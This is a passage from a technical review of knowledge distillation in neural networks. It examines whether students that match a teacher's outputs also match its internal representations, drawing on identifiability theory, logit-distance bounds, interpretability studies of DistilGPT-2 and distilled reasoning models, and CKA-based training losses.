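In other studies too, students that resembled their teacher more closely did not always perform better. Ojha and colleagues found that images designed to fool the teacher fooled distilled students more often than label-trained students, even when distillation had not improved accuracy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between students' fidelity to their teachers and their performance.

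The answer may depend on how much training data the student has. With the full dataset, distillation usually improves accuracy only slightly, and uniform targets can improve it as much or more. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and label smoothing by less than one, so the teacher's information was essential to the gain. Alignment between the student's and teacher's representations is a plausible cause of that gain. Testing this would require varying the students' similarity to the teacher, while holding the data and the teacher's outputs fixed, and checking whether accuracy changes with it.

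## Why can a student match its teacher's outputs and not its representations?

A distilled student's hidden layers must resemble its teacher's only as far as a network's outputs determine its representations. Matching the teacher's outputs exactly determines almost everything about the student's last hidden layer, but a close match may determine very little.

### Identical outputs determine the last layer

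Most classifiers and language models compute their final probabilities in the same way. The last hidden layer turns an input x into M numbers, f(x). Each label y, which may be an image class or a token (a word or part of one), has M weights of its own, g(y). The logit for a label is the inner product of the two, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

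Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear transformation turns one network's last hidden layer into the other's. The proof is short:

1. Take two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of a by that of b. The denominators cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).
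2. Both networks give the same probabilities, so this log-ratio is the same in both.
3. Repeat this for M pairs of labels. Put the M differences in label weights into the columns of a matrix L for one network and L′ for the other. Then

$$L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=A\,f'(x)\quad\text{with}\quad A=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$$

Each log-ratio measures the hidden layer, so M independent log-ratios determine a layer of M numbers. A representation is called identifiable when the outputs determine it in this way.

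The last step works only if L and L′ are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 labels. In the four-input example, a network that only tells cats from dogs has too few. Its two labels give only one log-ratio, which can't determine the activations of both the cat-dog neuron and the size neuron.

Language models usually have enough labels, but image classifiers often don't. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of neurons in its last hidden layer. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 512 neurons in that layer, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 2,048 neurons. The outputs of these image classifiers determine only the part of the representation that the output layer uses.

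Even when the condition holds, identical outputs guarantee a mean CCA of 1 but not a CKA of 1, because the transformation A may stretch some directions more than others. Gupta and colleagues proved the converse of the theorem, that such a transformation can leave every output unchanged.

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how similar real networks' representations are. Networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10 learned more similar representations when they were wider or were trained for longer or on more data. In a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the last layers might also be alike because they are closest to a shared training target.

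### Nearly identical outputs leave room for large differences

Suppose a teacher sees a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001. A student gives "cat" the same probability but swaps the other two. The KL divergence from teacher to student is

$$0.0009\,\ln\frac{0.0009}{0.0001}+0.0001\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.0009}=0.0008\times\ln 9\approx 0.0018$$

Although this loss is very small, the log-ratio of dog to truck is 2.2 for the teacher and −2.2 for the student. Since these log-ratios determine the last hidden layer, the two networks can represent the photograph quite differently. The difference barely affects KL because KL weights each label's error by the teacher's probability for that label.

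Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this problem can be as bad as one likes. They construct pairs of networks as follows:

1. Start with a network whose label weights g(y) all have the same length, ρ, but point in different directions. Each input's representation points most nearly towards the weights of its predicted label.
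2. Build a second network by shuffling the labels' directions and moving each cluster of inputs along with its label. Each input keeps the same angle to its own label, but the clusters now have different neighbours.
3. Increase ρ in both networks. Both become more certain of the same predictions, so the KL divergence between them falls towards zero. The hidden representations don't change at all, so they stay just as dissimilar.

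A simulation of such pairs gave these results:

| Length of the label weights (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same problem affects ordinary training. If each training input has one correct label, two networks can come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have very different representations.

It is less clear how often training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation so that they could plot it. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA was only 0.55.

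The rearranged clusters resemble the construction, but the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. The experiment therefore shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but not that they can do so when their output probabilities are close. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, which may make rearrangements more likely than in an ordinary network.

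Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the networks they construct. In a simpler classification task, they trained up to 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. Wider networks had more similar representations on average, and that similarity varied less between pairs.

### A distance that counts every label equally

A better measure of closeness would account for unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues proposed one based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, and proved that closeness by this measure limits how different the representations can be. But it is complicated, and their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart by this measure for the guarantee to apply.

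The same four researchers and Simon Buchholz use a simpler measure in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. The squared logit distance is

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two networks' logits for input x, each shifted to have a mean of zero. The shift is harmless because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the cat example, the logits differ by 0, ln 9 and −ln 9, so the distance is √2 × ln 9, or about 3.1. The errors on "dog" and "truck" count in full, however improbable those labels are.

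A small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA between the last hidden layers:

$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\,\mu_{\min}}$$

Here μ_min is the smallest variance of the teacher's logits along any of their M directions. If M = 10, μ_min = 2 and the squared distance is 1, mean CCA must be at least 0.95. The guarantee is weaker when the teacher's logits vary little along one direction, because a student can then miss that direction and still produce similar logits.

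The logit distance and KL are related by

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The left side means a student close to its teacher in logits is always close in KL. The right side holds only if both networks give every label a probability of at least τ, and even then it is very loose. If τ is 0.001, the factor in front of KL is about 191,000, so the bound guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only if KL is below about 0.000005. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so KL would have to be below about 0.00000004.

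No proof could improve this result much, because two networks can have a small KL divergence and still have quite different logits. Suppose one network gives a label a probability of 2τ and another gives it τ. As τ gets smaller, the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to τ, but the difference in the logits does not shrink. The same is true of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Mean CCA also fails to detect some differences between networks. Suppose we copy a network with a two-dimensional representation, then rotate the copy's hidden representations 45° one way and its label weights 45° the other way. Mean CCA is 1 for both the representations and the weights, but the two networks make different predictions. The researchers therefore define a second measure. They calculate the transformation A from the label weights, measure the distance that remains between f(x) and A f′(x), and average the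 result over many choices of labels. For networks that meet a slightly stronger diversity condition, this measure is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero.

### Matching logits instead of probabilities

To see whether the loss matters in practice, the researchers trained students to minimize either KL, the squared differences between logits or the absolute differences. They used three datasets:

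- **Synthetic data:** points on spirals, in seven classes, with a two-dimensional final representation.
- **CIFAR-100:** a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students, with 50 dimensions.
- **SUB:** generated pictures of birds from 33 species, with ten dimensions. Each picture also has one of 33 labelled attributes, such as the colour of the crest.

The experiments used five teachers for each of three datasets and five students of each kind per teacher. The teachers' accuracies on the three datasets were 99.9%, 54.0% and 91.5%.

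| Dataset | Student's loss | Accuracy | KL from teacher | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | absolute logit difference | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | absolute logit difference | 49.2% | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit difference | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
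| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| SUB | absolute logit difference | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| SUB | squared logit difference | 91.9% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Matching logits made the representations much more similar on all three datasets and had little effect on accuracy. Mean CCA should be fairly reliable here because the layers are narrow and the test sets contain thousands of inputs.

On the synthetic and bird datasets, though, the KL students had a higher KL from the teacher on test data than the other students did, even though they were trained to minimize it. Poor optimization or overfitting may therefore explain part of the gap. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer comparison because all three kinds of student had nearly the same KL, but at 1.3 their outputs were far from closely matching the teacher's. The closest example of a student that matches its teacher's outputs but not its representations is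 the KL student on synthetic data, which had a KL of 0.046 and a mean CCA of 0.58.

The logit-matching students on CIFAR-100 were not close to their teacher either, with a logit distance of about 17 (289 when squared). With 50 dimensions, the guarantee for mean CCA is informative only if the teacher's variance exceeds about 5.8 in every direction. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.77 is therefore mainly an experimental result.

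### Losing a concept without losing accuracy

The bird experiment also tested whether students keep information that their main task doesn't require. The researchers trained the teachers on both species and attributes, so that a linear classifier could predict attributes from the last hidden layer. They then trained similar classifiers, called probes, on the students' representations.

The probes identified the attribute correctly in 92% of pictures for the teachers, 72–75% for the logit-matching students, and 5.5% for the KL students, compared with 3% for random guessing. Yet the KL students were slightly better than the others at naming the species, so checking only species accuracy would not reveal that the attributes were missing.

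A theorem explains why matching logits helps. If a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher, some linear probe on the student can approximate it, with an error of at most

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lVert W\rVert^2\,d_{\text{logit}}^2$$

where W expresses the teacher's probe as a weighted combination of its logits and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. A student with nearly the same logits can use nearly the same combination. If the weights in W are large, small errors in the logits matter more and the guarantee is weaker.

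A teacher's logits for the 33 species can carry information about crest colour, much of it presumably in the scores of species to which the teacher assigns very low probability. KL barely penalises a student for getting those scores wrong. In a further test, the students' representations ranged from two to ten dimensions. KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three dimensions, but extra dimensions barely helped them retain attribute information. Logit-matching students needed six dimensions to match the teacher's species accuracy, and they retained more attribute information as dimensions were added.

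This case favoured logit matching because the researchers had trained the teachers to encode the attributes. In other teachers, the scores for unlikely labels may be mostly noise. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* acknowledges that a student trained on logits would then learn to copy the noise.

### Which networks and layers the theory covers

The theory applies only when there are more labels than representation dimensions, which is why the final layers in these experiments are so narrow. Most of the results also require the teacher and student to have equally wide final representations, whereas distillation often produces a narrower student. One result allows different widths, and it implies that a student with fewer dimensions than its teacher can't make the logit distance arbitrarily small, because it must lose at least the variance in the teacher's weakest directions.

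The third restriction is that the guarantees apply only to the last hidden layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend identifiability to earlier layers. They assume that the networks have reached the best possible loss and that this loss determines their outputs. If the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representations at an earlier layer match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to

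$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

The error is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly, but it grows quickly with distortion. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test directly. It seems unlikely to hold in a typical classifier, whose later layers pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. The result also assumes that the loss fully determines the outputs, so it offers no guarantee for a student whose outputs only come close to its teacher's.

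### Why distillation can still raise CKA

Ojha et al. and Lanzillotta et al. found that image classifiers often have higher CKA with their teacher when trained by distillation than when trained on labels. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns only whether a low KL guarantees similar representations. For example, distillation could raise a student's similarity from 0.4 to 0.5 and still leave it far from the teacher. The logit-distance experiments include no label-trained students, so they can't show whether the KL students, with a mean CCA of 0.52 on CIFAR-100, were closer to the teacher than label-trained students would have been.

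The choice of similarity measure may matter too. Suppose a teacher's last layer has three strong directions with a variance of 10 and seven weak ones with a variance of 1. A student reproduces the strong directions exactly, but its seven weak directions are unrelated to the teacher's. The student's mean CCA with the teacher is 0.3, while its CKA is 300/307, or about 0.98. If KL distillation mainly transfers the strong directions, it could raise CKA substantially and still leave mean CCA low. Computing CKA for the students in the logit-distance experiments would test this.

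Raising the temperature also narrows the gap between the two losses. The KL loss in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* has no temperature, but Hinton and colleagues' original distillation method uses one to soften the probabilities. In the cat example, a temperature of 5 changes the teacher's probabilities to about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. With the usual factor of T², the loss for swapping "dog" and "truck" rises from 0.0018 to 0.68. As the temperature grows, the loss approaches the squared logit distance divided by twice the number of labels, which is about 1.6 here. Distillation at a high temperature is therefore close to matching logits and should preserve more of the teacher's last layer than KL at a temperature of 1.

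Similarity can also come from sources the theory leaves out, such as shared training data, similar architectures and the way representations form early in training. These may be enough to make an image classifier's representations resemble its teacher's, even though a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee this.

The theory may also help explain Lanzillotta and colleagues' language models, whose distilled students often had lower CKA with the teacher than label-trained students did. A language model gives almost all tokens a tiny probability, and KL constrains the student least on those tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, since students trained on the correct next token don't learn the teacher's scores for unlikely tokens either.

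## What is preserved inside a distilled language model?

Interpretability researchers have traced how GPT-2 performs a few small tasks, down to the individual components. We can therefore check whether a student of GPT-2 kept particular mechanisms, as well as whether its layers are similar to GPT-2's. The main test case is DistilGPT-2, which has the same width as GPT-2 and half as many layers.

### Comparing two language models

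A language model splits text into tokens and computes a representation of every token at every layer. To get one matrix row per text, Faumi and Sumanathilaka averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text. They used 1,000 short stories of 64 to 256 tokens and computed debiased CKA on the resulting matrices, which had 1,000 rows and 768 columns. Averaging hides differences at single positions. If two models differ only at the last of 100 tokens, their averages differ by a hundredth of that difference.

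Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and from small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar representations because most of the total carries over from one layer to the next.

A few neurons with very large activations can also dominate CKA. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), which compares a student with six possible teachers, checks for this by setting the most active 1% of neurons in each layer to zero and recomputing the scores. For teachers from a different model family, similarity still dipped in the middle layers, so those neurons can't be the only cause.

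Models of different depth also raise the question of which layers to compare. GPT-2 has layers 0 to 11 and DistilGPT-2 has layers 0 to 5. Pairing by index compares the student's last layer with a layer halfway through the teacher. Pairing by relative depth matches student layer d with teacher layer

$$g=\left\lfloor \tfrac{11}{5}\,d\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, so the two last layers are compared with each other. (For student layers 3 and 4 the formula gives teacher layers 6 and 8, but the paper's list of pairs has 7 and 9.)

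| Pairing | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By relative depth | 0.9998 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| By index | 0.9998 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the teacher's sequence of representations into fewer steps instead of cutting it short. This description is reasonable, but distillation may not be the cause. Both models' last layers have to support next-token prediction, so any six-layer language model might match GPT-2 better at the end than in the middle.

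### The student began as a partial copy

DistilGPT-2's developers copied its starting weights from every other layer of GPT-2, then trained it to match GPT-2's probabilities and predict the actual next tokens. Pairing layers by relative depth compares each student layer with roughly the teacher layer that supplied its starting weights, so some of the similarity was there before distillation began.

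The choice of layers to copy can also affect performance. In *How to Distill your BERT* (2023), three-layer students of the language model RoBERTa did significantly better on one task when they started from the teacher's lower layers.

The missing control is a model that starts from the same copied layers and trains on the same text without the teacher's probabilities. Subtracting its CKA with GPT-2 from DistilGPT-2's would show how much similarity distillation added. Distillation might even have reduced the similarity, since Lanzillotta and colleagues' distilled language models often resembled the teacher less than models trained without one.

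### The task the student lost

In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2, early heads detect the repeated name, and heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce attention to it. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 then copy the other name to the output.

DistilGPT-2's accuracy was 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, while its teacher, GPT-2, reached 94.8%. On average, the right name's logit was 2.94 higher than the wrong name's in GPT-2 and 0.47 lower in DistilGPT-2. A logit 2.94 higher makes the right name about 19 times as probable as the wrong one, while a logit 0.47 lower makes it 0.63 times as probable. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that DistilGPT-2 may favour whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this.

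They used activation patching to find out which heads affect the answer:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save each head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt whose names no longer reveal the answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's preference for the right answer returns.

If replacing a head's output restores much of the preference, that head carries information needed for the task. Correlations between activations can't establish this, because a head may respond to the names without affecting the answer.

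Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched seven early heads in the student and recovered almost nothing. They also looked for student heads that had taken over from the name movers. The best match's attention pattern correlated at 0.78 with that of a GPT-2 name mover, but none of the candidates attended selectively to the right name.

### The task it kept

The other task is to complete a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 gave valid years a total probability of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for GPT-2.

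In GPT-2, the teacher model, early attention heads pass on the starting year and later heads compare it with possible endings. One of these later heads, head 1 in layer 9, has nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in layer 4 of the distilled student, with an average correlation of 0.945. The components that contribute most directly to the answer are also around layer 9 in the teacher and in layer 4 in the student.

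Patching supports the early part of this mechanism. In the student, restoring one of two early heads recovered 52% of the probability lost to corruption, and restoring the other recovered 47%. In the teacher, the figures were 61% and 56%. But Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not patch the student's comparison head, so the evidence that it does the same job is weaker.

Copied weights would explain the head's move from layer 9 to layer 4 more simply than the active remapping they describe. Their list pairs student layer 4 with teacher layer 9. If the developers copied the layers on that list (0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11), the student's head started identical to the one in GPT-2's layer 9.

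This would also complicate their explanation that the student lost the task because it lacks the late layers the mechanism needs. Three of GPT-2's five name movers are in layers 9 and 11, so the student would have started with copies of them. Training may have changed those heads, or they may have stopped working without the heads in the missing layers. The patching result would be less informative too, since heads with the same numbers in the two models would often have come from different layers.

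### Fewer heads do more of the work

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) provide further evidence that the student inherited particular heads. They compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on a task where numbers such as 1, 2, 3 and 4 appear among unrelated words and the model must predict the next number. To remove a component, they replaced its activations with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept the components whose removal reduced the difference between the logits for the right and wrong answers by at least 20%, then matched heads across the two models by what they attended to.

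| Function | Teacher head | Student head | Teacher's loss without it | Student's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | none | 28% | – |
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Help find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

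All three surviving heads kept their number, and their layers fit the list of pairs. With 12 heads per layer, all three would keep their number by chance about once in 1,728 cases. The missing head was in layer 1, which is not on the list. Inheritance is therefore a good explanation for much of what survived. It doesn't explain everything, because head 5 in layer 1 strongly affects the year task in both models, even though the student's layer 1 would have come from the teacher's layer 2.

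Haskins and Adams also found signs of compression. One MLP in the student resembled two consecutive MLPs in GPT-2, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and they concluded that the student's MLP had merged the functions of those two.

The student depended more heavily on each remaining component. On average, removing one degraded DistilGPT-2 four times as much as GPT-2. The ratio was about 2.7 for BERT and DistilBERT, and 2.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a compressed version with half as many parameters. Some increase is expected, since spreading the same work over half as many components would double the average effect. Haskins and Adams take the results as a sign that students will perform worse on unusual inputs, but these experiments only removed components and did not test such inputs.

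They also propose a score that, unlike CKA, accounts for how important each component is to a task:

$$A=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\big(1-|I_t-I_s|\big)$$

M matches each teacher component t with the most similar student component s, and S is the similarity between them. Each I is the damage caused by removing a component, divided by the largest damage caused by removing any component of the same model.

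GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.945 on the number task and 0.918 on indirect objects. But in this study too, the student preferred the wrong name, with an average logit difference of −0.29, compared with 3.26 for GPT-2. The high score probably reflects the components that hardly matter in either model. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so if the five name movers contributed nothing to the sum, the score could fall by at most 5/156, or about 0.03. Like CKA, the score can therefore stay high even when a small mechanism is lost.

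### Which features does a reasoning model gain?

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, studied models that learned from a teacher's written reasoning. They compared three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their tool was a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models using one shared dictionary of features. On each token only a few features are active, and each has a separate direction in each model. The lengths of these directions, $\lVert d_A\rVert$ in the base model and $\lVert d_B\rVert$ in the distilled one, show how a feature is divided between them:

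$$\text{share of the distilled model}=\frac{\lVert d_B\rVert}{\lVert d_A\rVert+\lVert d_B\rVert}$$

Baek and Tegmark trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on 400 million tokens, using activations halfway through each network. A feature's share is 0.5 if both models use it equally and near 1 if it is specific to the distilled model. Most features were common to both models. Those specific to the distilled models included features for checking a calculation and for reconsidering an earlier step, often at the word "wait".

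Removing reasoning features made the distilled model much less likely to produce words such as "wait" or "therefore", but hardly affected the base model. Some of this difference follows from the test's design, because the removed features all had larger direction vectors in the distilled model. Steering gives more direct evidence. When the researchers added a single feature's direction to the activations, the distilled model produced a long deliberation about 5 − 1.

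These results show what changed during distillation, but not whether the new features match DeepSeek-R1's, because the crosscoder never received the teacher's activations. Some of these features may not be new, because Baek and Tegmark trained the crosscoder with a penalty that weights active features by the length of their directions. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that this common type of penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

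Yu and colleagues included the teacher in their study of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Their student was the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Baek and Tegmark had examined, and they trained it with three different teachers.

The student gained no features from any of its teachers. For at least 98% of its frequently used features, the activation frequency changed by less than 20%. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them, and the student's share of those features was 0.19 both before and after training. However, the student changed how it used some shared features. With one teacher, a feature for "wait" became active 35% less often, almost matching the teacher's 34% reduction.

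This doesn't contradict Baek and Tegmark, since the student had already been through distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and may have acquired its reasoning features then.

### High CKA when distillation fails

In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used CKA to measure how much on-policy distillation changes a student's representations. Some of the teachers were copies of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and others were larger models. The table shows the fraction of the initial accuracy gap to the teacher that the student closed, and the lowest CKA across layers between the student before and after training.

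| Student | Teacher | Gap closed | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Further-trained copy | 77% | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-14B | 13% | 0.985 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | Further-trained copy | 71% | 0.990 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | Skywork-7B | 20% | 0.999 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | R1-Distill-7B | 16% | 0.999 |

CKA between the student before and after distillation was at least 0.985 in every run, whether distillation worked or stalled. The successful run changed the student's representations less than the stalled run did on code, but more than the stalled runs did on maths. Zhao and colleagues warn that high CKA does not show that a student has reproduced its teacher's behaviour. These scores couldn't show that anyway, because the researchers did not compute CKA between the students and the larger teachers.

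The scores may also understate the change. The maths comparison uses only 143 prompts for a model with 1,536 neurons per layer, without correcting for small-sample bias. For unrelated random matrices of that size, the bias formula gives a CKA of 0.91. Pooling different kinds of prompt can also raise the scores. In the code run with Qwen3-14B, the lowest CKA was 0.985 across three benchmarks combined but 0.88 on one of them alone.

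### Recovering accuracy after compression

In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used distillation to repair compressed models. The teacher is the original model, and the student is a copy damaged by quantization, which stores weights less precisely, or pruning, which removes some of them. For the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, they compared the last hidden layers of the student and teacher before and after the repair, using matrices with one row per token.

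| Compression | Task | Accuracy before and after repair | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | Tool use | 40.2% → 52.6% | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| 4-bit quantization | Science | 51.1% → 59.2% | 0.859 → 0.868 |
| 40% pruning | Tool use | 47.4% → 56.7% | 0.757 → 0.742 |
| 40% pruning | Science | 42.4% → 45.8% | 0.856 → 0.851 |
| 50% pruning | Tool use | 51.5% → 60.8% | 0.666 → 0.541 |
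| 50% pruning | Science | 40.2% → 46.6% | 0.792 → 0.799 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a pruned model can recover without its representations moving back towards the original's. Tool use, which had the largest fall in CKA, is a poor example of this, though, because the original model's accuracy was also 51.5%. The 50% pruning had done no harm there, so the student was learning something new. The test has only 97 questions, so the gain amounts to nine more correct answers.

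The science results after pruning are better evidence, because accuracy had fallen from 52.7% and then partly recovered while CKA hardly changed. After quantization, CKA and accuracy both rose on both tasks, but CKA rose by only about 0.01. When Liu and colleagues penalised similarity while repairing another quantized model, CKA fell to about 0.33, yet the model still gained 6.7 points, compared with 8.3 without the penalty.

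### What CKA can detect

CKA can show which layers correspond in two language models and whether training has greatly rearranged a layer. It is much less sensitive to the loss of one mechanism. Suppose a teacher's layer uses 100 equally strong directions and the student reproduces 99 of them exactly. Their CKA is √0.99, about 0.995, even if the missing direction carries the name the model needs to choose.

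The DistilGPT-2 comparison made such a loss even harder to detect, because the CKA scores came from ordinary stories averaged over all their tokens. A better test would use the indirect-object prompts and compare activations at the last token, where the model predicts the name. A drop in CKA there, relative to a six-layer control that can still do the task, would suggest where the student differs. Testing whether that difference causes the wrong answers would still require patching.

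## What happens when similarity is made the training target?

If matching outputs doesn't reliably give a student its teacher's representations, researchers can train it to match them directly. CKA is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the student's weights to raise its CKA with the teacher. A typical loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,q)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\lambda\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(H_T,H_S)\big)$$

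where $H_T$ and $H_S$ hold the activations of a chosen teacher layer and a chosen student layer for one batch of inputs. The teacher stays fixed. Some methods leave out one of the first two terms.

### Comparing layers of different width

A small student usually has narrower layers than its teacher, so we can't subtract one set of activations from the other. An older solution, hint learning, trains a matrix P that maps the student's activations to the teacher's width. It minimizes the distance between $H_S P$ and $H_T$ and discards P after training. CKA doesn't require such a matrix because a batch of n inputs gives an n × n table of dot products regardless of the layer's width.

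The two losses also penalize different errors. In the four-input example, suppose the teacher has a cat-dog neuron and an equally strong size neuron, and the student has both, but its size neuron is 100 times weaker. A learned projection can multiply that neuron's output by 100, which brings the loss to zero, whereas the CKA between teacher and student is only 0.71.

In 2019 Tung and Mori proposed similarity-preserving distillation, which scales each row of two tables of dot products to length 1 and minimizes the squared difference between the tables. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, replaced the squared difference with 1 − CKA, computed near the end of the network on batches of 128 images. They report higher accuracy than similarity-preserving distillation and two related methods on three image datasets,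 using one fixed random seed.

Saha and colleagues argue that the earlier losses penalize a student for working at a different scale, and that CKA avoids this by using a cosine instead of a Euclidean distance. This is only partly right. Scaling each row to length 1 already cancels any uniform scaling of the activations, and the CKA loss is itself a squared Euclidean distance:

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{K}{\lVert K\rVert_F}-\frac{L}{\lVert L\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2$$

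where K and L are the two centered tables. The real changes are that CKA centers the tables and scales each one as a whole.

In *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a similar relation to connect CKA to maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. Across nine teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of their CKA loss on hidden layers was higher than that of hint learning by an average of 2.6 percentage points, similarity-preserving distillation by 1.8 and ordinary output matching by 1.2. However, DKD, a newer method that uses only the outputs, did better than the CKA loss in all eight pairs for which they report its accuracy.

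Small batches are a problem for CKA losses because each table compares only the inputs in one batch. Object detectors often train on two or four images per processor, so Zhou and colleagues divide each image's activations into patches and compare the patches with one another.

### Narrower language models

Dasgupta and Cohn (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*. They minimized 1 − √CKA and combined statistics from several batches before computing the score, because a single batch gives a noisy estimate. Their teachers were BART for summarizing news articles and its multilingual version, mBART, for translating English into Romanian.

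Each size of student had three versions, one trained with the CKA loss, one with a learned projection and one with no loss on the hidden layers. All three also learned from the teacher's output probabilities. The scores below measure overlap with a reference text (ROUGE-L for summaries, BLEU for translations).

| Student | No hidden-layer loss | Learned projection | CKA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
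| BART, 80 million parameters | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| BART, 239 million | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| mBART, 122 million | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| mBART, 300 million | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

The CKA loss helped every student, especially the smallest ones, which gained the most. For the translation models, the result also depended on first distilling on general multilingual text. Without that stage, the smallest CKA student scored only 8.9.

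The comparison with learned projections is less clear. Dasgupta and Cohn gave all the loss terms equal weight, but the size of the projection loss, unlike that of the CKA loss, depends on the scale of the activations. The projection loss might have done better with its own weight. The smallest mBART did not converge in the first stage when trained with the projection loss.

### Is Procrustes distance a better target?

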